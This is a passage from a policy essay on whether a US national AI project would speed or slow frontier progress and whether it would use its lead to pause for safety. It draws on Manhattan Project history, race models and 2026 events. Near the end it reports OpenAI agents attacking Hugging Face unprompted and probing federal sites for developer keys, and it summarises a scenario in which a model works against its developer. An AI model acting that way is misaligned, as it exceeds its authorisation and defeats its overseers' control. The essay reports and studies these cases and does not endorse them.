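(n/m − 1) / (n − 1)

If 100 researchers are split evenly into ten compartments, two chosen at random have a 9 percent chance of being in the same one. So if a random colleague knows the answer to a researcher's problem, the two usually won't be able to discuss it. Managers would improve those odds by grouping related work, but they can't always tell in advance what is related. When a model gets worse during training, the cause may be the data, the algorithm or a faulty chip, and an engineer who can see only one of them may look in the wrong place.

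Groves limited what workers across the Manhattan Project could know about each other's work, with some bad results. Workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium in water without knowing that water slows neutrons, so less uranium is needed to start a chain reaction. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the danger.

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow much freer discussion inside Los Alamos. Scientific staff could attend a weekly colloquium, where colleagues explained the laboratory's main problems and progress. Groves disliked the risk, but this openness was possible because the scientists could hardly talk to anyone outside. The laboratory was behind a fence on a remote mesa, and censors read the mail. A modern project could also allow open discussion within a similarly isolated site, though many AI researchers would probably not want to leave San Francisco for one.

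The physicist Richard Feynman later described how openness sped up work at Los Alamos. A group of young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months, which is nine times as fast. But Feynman had also taken over the group, and they had learned to run several problems at once. The story shows that secrecy can waste people's effort, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

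Openness at Los Alamos also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, spy for the Soviet Union. He gave the Soviets a detailed account of the implosion bomb. An AI project that let its teams share more information might progress faster and still lose its lead if somebody stole the results.

Private developers also keep secrets. They publish less than they used to, and OpenAI has limited some projects to employees with specific permission. State secrecy would therefore add delay only to the extent that its rules were stricter than the companies' own. Stricter rules would also make it harder to bring in outside safety researchers.

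### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence on whether a developer would cooperate under pressure. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which largely sided with Anthropic.

The military had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.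 The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

| Measure | Purpose | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | To compel service without the two limits | Threatened, not used |
| Orders by Trump and Hegseth, 27 February | To cut Anthropic off from agencies and military contractors | District court found them unlawful in August |
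| Defense procurement law, Section 3252 | To exclude Anthropic from sensitive military systems | District court ruled against the Pentagon in August |
| Supply chain law of 2018, Section 4713 | To keep Claude out of military and contractors' systems | Appeals court upheld it in September; rehearing request pending |

The two courts considered different laws and reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives. The district judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit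 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

Anthropic kept its two limits under pressure, though it had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The two sides also kept working together. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, a Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a possible deal. In April the company briefed officials on its new model, Mythos, and several agencies later gained access to it.

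The reported harm was mostly commercial. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and at least one partner switched to another model for a government contract. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude. Anthropic claims in a lawsuit that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The district court had suspended some of the measures from late March.

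There is little sign that the dispute hurt recruitment. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired founders of OpenAI and xAI and a senior Microsoft executive during 2026. The dispute may have attracted people who admired the company's stand, but the article doesn't connect the hires to it. Some researchers elsewhere took Anthropic's side. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the district court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about AI's risks, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals case. However, signing a brief is much easier than resigning, and these employees were a tiny share of the industry's staff.

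The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about a takeover of research. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Under a single national project, the government would have no other American developer to switch to, which would give the staff more power, but the staff would also have no other American employer at the frontier.

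According to the court order, Anthropic can't change or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the military, and improving one means training a replacement. So the government could keep using a seized model even if everyone who built it quit, but it would need capable researchers to build the next one.

### What might keep them

Patriotism could help persuade researchers to stay and accept secrecy, especially in a war. Many scientists joined Los Alamos because they feared a German bomb, and they put up with censored mail and poor housing. But Oppenheimer and many of his colleagues left within months of Japan's surrender. Competition with China might inspire some American researchers in the same way. It would be less likely to persuade the large share who grew up in China, and some of them might face suspicion even if they were loyal.

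Exclusive access to a merged project's chips is probably a stronger attraction, especially if scientists could choose their own experiments. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could fall behind despite privileged access to state compute if it lost its best researchers or worked too slowly.

The government could also ban private frontier work, which would remove researchers' main alternative at home to working for it. It can also restrict some jobs abroad. In October 2022 it barred Americans and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a license, and some left their jobs there. But a similar rule for AI would not bind foreign researchers who went home. Americans could still retire, teach or work on less advanced AI, and a ban couldn't make them work hard for the government.

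The other reply is that models are starting to do research themselves, so individual researchers will matter less. If so, a national project could lose more of its staff without slowing down. But it would depend more heavily on the few people who direct the models and check their results. It would need them most in the first months after a government takeover, when they would also be waiting for security clearances and deciding whether to stay.

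## Which effect would dominate for AI?

A national project would probably lose some researchers and several months of work in a takeover, but merging the developers' chips would move it forward by up to about a year. Which effect dominates depends on the size of each and on how soon a given capability would have arrived anyway. The best-known writers on the subject argue more about whether government control would speed up or slow down progress than about how much, and they often mean different things by speed.

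### What the two sides claim

Aschenbrenner expects that, once the government takes charge, "the trillion-dollar cluster will be built in record-speed". Situational Awareness describes Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the project gathering the best scientists and every AI chip officials can find. He also thinks no private company could protect its models from an all-out Chinese spying effort, because that would take help from the intelligence agencies and physical protection for the data centers.

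The argument about spying concerns America's lead over China. If China can copy each new American model, the two countries stay roughly level however fast the Americans work. Better security would then lengthen the lead without making any capability arrive sooner.

Aschenbrenner also expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the bomb, blamed slow officials for at least a year's delay. He wants the government to step in a couple of years before AI development reaches its most dangerous stage, partly because it takes time to build "a functioning merged lab". He thinks the most likely arrangement would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture, more than a laboratory of government employees. He says little about how fast the AI companies would progress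 on their own.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the opposite view in The Free Press in March 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that private companies built the strongest models, even in China, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software. He also says that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and that bureaucratic procurement would destroy the companies and give the lead to America's rivals. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), a post on Cowen's blog, quotes his alternative of "tech accelerationism mixed with capitalism" and a careful approach to military purchases.

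Cowen is right about who builds China's best models, but his point about procurement applies mainly to a government that owns the developers or pays for most of their work. When the Pentagon took four years to buy cloud computing, the delay hurt the Pentagon but hardly affected Amazon or Microsoft.

Policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a broader case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and argues that nationalization would "substitute political decision-making for this process and stagnate markets". Officials would have to choose which companies and technical solutions to support. The history of reasoning models makes his concern plausible, since one developer found the method and the others copied it. But Thierer's warning also covers government shareholdings, and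 a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would not let the government choose its training methods. His claim is also about innovation in general, and a country with less innovative AI products could still train a more capable model sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more concerned with how long a new arrangement would take to set up. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to companies whose shares people around the world can buy, while governments set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. He considers this especially suitable if artificial general intelligence is close, because the present system already works roughly this way. A treaty-based project could take a long time to negotiate, and he notes that no national government was publicly known to be running a frontier effort.

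In one version of Bostrom's plan, the government gives a single company subsidies and antitrust waivers and lets it buy its competitors. That company could pool the industry's chips without the state owning any of them. It would still have to combine rival teams, but it could keep its own pay, shares and purchasing rules. The gain from a merger therefore doesn't depend on nationalization.

### The private money that a project would displace

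Some AI safety researchers expect centralization to slow AI down a great deal, and they don't think the Manhattan Project is a counterexample. Before the government's crash program, almost nobody was paying to build an atomic bomb, so nearly all of its spending was an addition. A national AI project would take over work that companies already pay for. The change in total effort is

S − c × P

where S is what the state spends, P is what private companies would have spent, and c is the share of that private effort the project brings to a stop. For the bomb, P was close to zero and c hardly mattered. For AI, S might be the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagine, and P the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026. The project then adds to the total only if it stops less than 42 percent of the private effort.

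*Soft Nationalization* draws a similar contrast with nuclear research. It estimates that frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and involves tens of thousands of people, and it argues that no government has nationalized a comparable industry. It predicts that officials will use a growing range of controls over the companies and describes a single project as unlikely.

History mostly supports the argument about displaced effort. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had almost no private work to disrupt, and Operation Warp Speed mostly added to what the vaccine companies were already spending.

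The B-29 bomber shows that an existing industry doesn't have to hinder a government project. *Situational Awareness* notes that the B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project and that Boeing, an established aircraft company, built it. No airline was paying for a long-range bomber, so the government displaced little private work. According to *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, most military technologies resemble the B-29 more than the atomic bomb, and governments can keep their military secrets without controlling a whole industry.

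Fusion power is a more doubtful example. In the 1960s many research groups were trying different reactor designs. Governments later put most of their fusion funding into the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor that seemed to need to be built ever larger, and progress was slow for decades. Critics think concentrating the funding kept researchers from finding better designs. But strong enough magnets and materials may not have existed yet, in which case the field centralized because fusion was hard and expensive.

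The formula also overestimates the loss for AI. A national project would take over the chips, buildings and code that private companies had paid for, and many of the staff would stay. Much of the private effort would therefore continue, and the project's speed would depend on how well its new managers used it.

Displacement would matter much less if private funding collapsed. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for a takeover in that situation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Their main complaint is that market incentives turned both companies away from the public interest, but their scenario also bears on speed, because even a badly run state project would make faster progress than leaving the work abandoned. But investors were nowhere near abandoning Anthropic when it went public in November 2026.

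### How long would a merged project stay ahead?

Suppose that merging the developers stops all work for D years. The project then gains G years of progress at once by pooling chips and results, and afterwards moves at f times the pace that private developers would have kept up. After t years the private developers would have made t years of progress, while the project has made G + f × (t − D). If f is below 1 and G is larger than D, the project falls behind the private path after

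T = (G − fD) / (1 − f)

With a gain of one year, a delay of six months and f at 0.8, T is three years. If f is 0.5, T is only a year and a half. The table uses the same numbers to show when the project would reach particular capabilities.

| When private developers would get there | National project, f = 0.8 | National project, f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months |
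| 2 years | 1 year 9 months | 2 years 6 months |
| 3 years | 3 years | 4 years 6 months |
| 5 years | 5 years 6 months | 8 years 6 months |

The same takeover can therefore speed up one capability and delay another. If the decisive capabilities are a year away, a merger could bring them forward even if Cowen is right about bureaucracy. It would probably delay them if they are five years away, unless the project can match the private pace.

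The project could be ahead only very briefly. A one-year gain is at the high end, because pooling chips is probably worth six to 11 months once algorithmic progress is counted. With a gain of nine months, a merger delay of eight months (the average wait for a top secret clearance in early 2025), and f still at 0.8, the project pulls ahead after eight months and falls behind again five months later. If the merger delay is longer than the gain, the project never gets ahead.

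All of this assumes that the government project progresses more slowly than private developers would have. If it progresses faster (f above 1), it eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, however long the merger takes. The long-run answer therefore depends much more on f than on the size of the initial gain.

The model leaves out several things that would help the project. Work would probably not stop completely, because teams could keep training models while lawyers settled ownership. New public money could raise f where suppliers had spare capacity. Private progress might also slow on its own. If private developers dropped to half their old pace after a funding crash, a project running at 0.8 would stay ahead of them.

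Other omissions make the model too favorable to the project. The pooled chips would come into use gradually, and progress could be slowest in the first months, while staff were leaving. The model also leaves out foreign developers. They would limit how much a slow American project could delay progress at the worldwide frontier, but they could also take the lead.

### What would determine the project's pace?

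No historical case gives a value for f. Much of f would come from small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run first and when to abandon a training run. With several developers, the frontier moves at the speed of whichever makes these decisions best, while a single project depends on one set of managers.

The effect could be large. Suppose the speeds of five developers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent, which is a guess. The fastest will on average be about 23 percent faster than a typical one, so a national project with typical management would have an f of about 0.8 before any loss of staff or extra paperwork. A government could do better by putting the leading company's managers in charge. But customers and investors constantly reconsider which managers to back, while a government would have trouble knowing two years later whether the ones it chose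 were still the best.

Meta's experience suggests that developers with similar resources can get very different results. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted in Marginal Revolution (2026), write that Meta planned to spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defense, and was "still failing to catch up". At the end of 2025, Meta had more than 80% as much compute as Anthropic. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a post in jhallard's personal newsletter, attributes such differences partly to particular combinations of researchers, leaders and mission, which a company can't recreate just by hiring expensive people.

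A merged project would be in a better position than Meta because it would start with the leading teams. Its managers could lose that advantage by reorganizing the teams, so the safest approach would be to leave each team alone and give it more chips.

### If models do more of the research

Automation would make the loss of researchers less costly. As a rough illustration, let h be how productive the remaining staff are compared with the original workforce, and let a be the weight of compute, as opposed to people, in research. The pace after the merger is then

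f = h^(1 − a)

with the pooled chips counted separately in G. Suppose the project loses half of its human research capacity, so h is 0.5. If research depends entirely on people, f is also 0.5, and private developers would overtake after a year and a half. If compute has a weight of one half, f is about 0.7 and they overtake after a little over two years. At a weight of 0.9, f is 0.93 and the project stays ahead for about eight years. These figures again use a one-year gain and a six-month delay.

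The real weight is unknown, but it would probably rise during the project as models did more of the work. A project that lost half its researchers would then fall behind the private path fastest at the start and more slowly later.

Automation could also make research faster, and a pause would then mean losing more progress. If private progress doubled in speed, a six-month halt would lose as much as a year's halt at the old rate.

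The gain from pooling would shrink at the same time. Having 3.5 times as many chips is worth about six months of progress if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, but only about three months if it grows a hundredfold. Automation therefore helps a merged project that keeps working through the takeover and hurts one that stops to reorganize, so the length of the interruption matters more than it did when researchers did everything themselves.

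### Ranking the forms of control

The table ranks measures from most likely to speed up frontier AI in the United States to most likely to slow it down. It includes some kinds of government help that fall short of control. The order is a judgment, and the last column gives the basis for each entry.

| Measure | Likely effect on pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits, visas and grid connections | Some speedup | Known waits for power and approvals; the size is a judgment |
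| Public money for new equipment factories | Speedup after a few years | Warp Speed supports the direction; the size is a judgment |
| Priority ratings | Speedup for the favored developer, less or none for the industry | Arithmetic of a fixed queue |
| Purchase contracts | Little | Developers already have other customers |
| Minority stake | Little | Judgment |
| Reporting and voluntary review | Little, perhaps a slight slowdown | Judgment |
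| Single national project | Possible speedup for a year or two, then probably a slowdown | The break-even model, with assumed numbers |
| Mandatory approval of training runs | Slowdown that depends on the length of the review | Judgment |
| State ownership of separate developers | Slowdown | Judgment |

State ownership of separate developers ranks last because it would bring most of the disruption of a takeover without the gain from pooling. The government could improve the arrangement by sharing chips among the companies it owned, which would make it more like a single project.

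Minority stakes attract more political attention than their likely effect on speed justifies. Fortune (2026) reports that AI companies and populists on the left and right praised Trump's idea of taking them, while the media owner Michael Bloomberg attacked it. A stake could make it cheaper for a developer to raise money, or it could let officials interfere in the company's decisions. Neither effect is likely to be large if the government holds 5 or 10 percent of the shares and has no power over research.

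A government can also interrupt a developer without owning any of it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users after the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The company said officials had not given specific details of their security concern. An order like this immediately cuts off customers and revenue. If it also covered the developer's foreign employees, it could also slow work on the next model.

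China's approach resembles the entries at the top of the table more than those at the bottom. Fortune describes a bargain in which the government provides compute while companies compete for investment and customers.

The single national project is the hardest option to rank. It would move to the top if the government kept the best teams together, avoided a long interruption and brought new power plants and chip supplies into use. It would drop close to the bottom if the merger lost more time than the pooled chips saved.

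## Would a single national project spend its lead on safety?

A single national project might stay ahead of the private path for a year or two. Some people who worry about AI's dangers see that as a reason to create one. They hope the project would build a lead over China and then use it to slow down when the work became most dangerous.

The argument has three steps. First, merging the American developers ends the race between them, so nobody has to cut corners to beat a domestic rival. Second, pooling their chips widens the lead over China. Third, the project can then slow down or stop for some months without China overtaking it. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early version of the first step. In it, the company promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to help it instead.

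Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson test this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They find it very unclear whether centralizing would help, but their best guess is that it would do harm overall, mainly by concentrating so much power in one organization.

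### Ending the race at home

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of why competition makes developers careless. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

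Two other numbers matter. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each settles on

s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. A team that takes slightly less care improves its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. With more rivals, a team is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less reason to be careful.

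If μ and e are both 1, six teams, say five American developers and one Chinese, would have an 83 percent chance of disaster. Merging the American developers would leave two teams and lower the chance to 50 percent. Nobody can measure μ or e for AI, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

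They found one exception, when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors, so adding teams lowers the risk if capability matters enough. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

A merger could also change the enmity between teams, e. The risk depends on e multiplied by the number of teams, n, so going from six teams to two lowers the risk only if enmity less than triples. An American company might not mind much if another American company won, but a national project created to beat China could mind a great deal if China won. In the model, six teams with an enmity of 0.25 have a 33 percent chance of disaster, compared with 50 percent for two bitter rivals. The comparison is rough because the model gives every pair of teams the same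 enmity.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that ending the domestic race would make a big difference. Teams inside the project might compete with each other, and the government could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinize each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate. A merger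 would end both the competition over safety practices and the race to superintelligence.

### Widening the lead over China

The second step treats going faster now as a way to go slower later. Forethought accepts the logic, since a country that is further ahead has less reason to rush. But a merger would affect the lead in other ways besides pooling chips. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas could slow the United States. China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it more efficiently. It could also try to slow the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan.

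A single project could also lose its lead to theft. One project should be easier to protect than several, and it could draw on the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might steal from it before its defenses were ready. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell which effect would be larger.

The time available for a pause is

σ × (L + G − R)

where L is the lead before the merger, G is what the merger adds, R is what China's response takes away, and σ is the share of the remaining lead that the project spends. The table assumes a lead of 6 months and a gain of 12, which is at the high end for a merger.

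| China's response removes | Lead left | Pause if the project spends a quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 4.5 months | 9 months | 13.5 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |

Separate developers can slow down too. If they spent a quarter of their original six-month lead, they would pause for a month and a half. A merged project that spent a quarter of its lead after a strong Chinese response would pause for just as long, so the merger would have given it no extra time.

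The table also leaves out lost safety research time. The extra 12 months of lead come from faster American work, so the dangerous stage arrives 12 months sooner. Safety researchers lose a year before that stage, and a six-month pause gives them back half of it. This is a good trade only if a month of research during the dangerous stage is worth more than two months before it.

A single national project might spend its lead on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. It compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, it argues, are very informative. If that is right, time spent studying them is valuable, but that includes the months that a merger would skip.

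### The Manhattan Trap

A larger lead could also make China more dangerous, because a country that expects to lose its security for good has a strong reason to act before its rival finishes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions, which might lead the United States to race, also make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy.

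Pausing would be risky for a national project because the United States would be close to a decisive weapon without yet having it, and China would have months to steal it, sabotage it or attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will. Suppose a country gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is better when

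3q > 2q + (1 − q)

which means when q is above one half. Inspections and shared information could raise q, so Katzke and Futerman believe cooperation is achievable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

All of this depends on giving 2 points to a side that races alone. If racing alone were worth 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and each side would race. People will score it higher the more likely they think the winner is to control its AI. Amodei is somewhere in between, because he takes loss of control seriously but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

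A national project could raise or lower q. It would give Chinese negotiators a single American organization to inspect, but they would have little reason to trust it if the US government had created it to beat them.

### Would its leaders stop?

In one version of the 2013 race model, every team knows how capable the others are. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), it spends its whole lead on safety, because it gains nothing from finishing early except beating the others. A real government might also want powerful AI soon for its armed forces or its economy, and would then spend less of its lead on safety.

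Hadshar and Davidson point out that if politicians promote merging AI projects into one as the way to beat China, a pause becomes politically harder even when the lead is larger.

The Manhattan Project had almost this problem. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The United States had started the project mainly because it feared a German bomb, and its lead over Germany was now practically unlimited. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up than after that surrender.

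After a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts in their capsule on 27 January 1967, NASA didn't fly another crew for almost 21 months. In that time, engineers removed flammable materials, designed a hatch that the crew could open in seconds, and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad.

Several things made it easier for NASA to stop. The fire was public, it had killed the program's own people, and another one could have ended the program. Kennedy's deadline was almost three years away. Most of the work continued, including three uncrewed flights, and the Lunar Module was not ready anyway. The Soviet Union could not take advantage of the delay, because one of its cosmonauts died in a crash that April and it flew no more crews until October 1968.

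The Manhattan Project had no public disaster, and the people in danger were mostly in enemy cities. The United States was also still fighting Japan. Its leaders believed each month of delay would mean more American deaths, and a pause would have given them nothing they wanted.

An AI project would be more like Apollo if it had an embarrassing accident before its models could cause irreversible harm. It would be more like the bomb program if the only warnings were forecasts and test results that officials could keep secret.

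### Who slowed down in 2026?

Private developers have already had accidents of this kind, and some slowed down despite the competition. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026; ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 18 August 2026).

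The second pause came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that one group of agents found developer keys for Education Department data, and another reposted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It later gave 1 October as the end date.

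On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No accident at Anthropic had forced the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei, its CEO, wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait, at first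 for 60 to 90 days, but he calls pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

The White House has been much less willing to slow down. Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called in September for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Trump also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

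Later that month, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. The argument that a national project would use its lead for safety depends on a president who sees a large lead as a chance to slow down, but Trump sees it as something to protect. He did agree with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers, so he doesn't reject all cooperation.

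Congress has not acted either. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. They quote David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissing Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" that would suit large companies and hurt small ones.

So in 2026 a national project would have moved the decision on whether to pause from executives who sometimes paused to a president who said he wouldn't. This is a serious problem for the argument, but not a permanent one, because another president could disagree with Trump, or a bad enough accident could change his mind. Company pauses have also been short, and executives benefit from looking responsible. According to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. They might press for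 this inside a national project if it hired them and let them speak.

### How much time would be enough?

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, an 18-month lead would be worth having. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. On that view, a merger wouldn't provide enough time even if the project spent its whole lead on safety, and the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

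Lifland also estimates how much the proposed measures would delay AI. A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

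Amodei calls those six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because a company can lose its position when a training run is late, even while its researchers keep improving their methods. If a national project used its lead to pause training of its largest model but let all other research continue, it might announce a six-month pause and gain much less than six months.

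### Writing the pause into the project

The government could try to settle in advance how the project would use its lead, by writing the rules into the law that created it. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. Amodei wants an agency that can lengthen the waiting period and block training runs. Both proposals are for separate companies, but a national project could adopt them. Congress could withhold money for each larger training run until outside evaluators had approved it.

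Under such a rule, work would stop unless officials acted to continue it. Experience with defense programs suggests they usually would. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, a weapon program with extreme cost growth must end unless the Pentagon certifies that it is essential. The Pentagon certified OCX, the GPS control system, in 2016 and kept paying for it for another decade.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. It might also have to publish its risk analyses. But they worry that a project with so much power could ignore its checks and balances. A government can repeal its own restrictions, whereas competing companies limit each other even if no one enforces a rule.

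Their alternative is to keep the companies separate and require a central body's approval before anyone trains a much more capable model. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, believes the government could already, with little preparation, make American companies slow down. If so, a domestic pause doesn't require a merger, though a merger might still help the US stay ahead of China during the pause.

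That is roughly how the merger works in *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a "scenario forecast" that lays out one possible future month by month. In late 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its best model is working against it. A leak makes this public while China is only about two months behind. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the model.

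The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it restricts the model, brings in outside safety researchers and returns to AI systems whose reasoning people can read. In this second ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the other American developers' chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from about a fifth to half. The extra chips help it stay ahead of China while it rebuilds its models more safely.

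In this scenario, the companies merge after the decision to slow down. That order avoids the main drawback in the worked example, because pooling the chips no longer brings the dangerous stage forward. But it leaves very little time to combine the companies, and the scenario is not evidence that a real committee would vote to stop. In December 2026, Lifland recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed, the fallback was to go as slowly as the American lead allows.

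## Would friction slow safety work as much as capability work?

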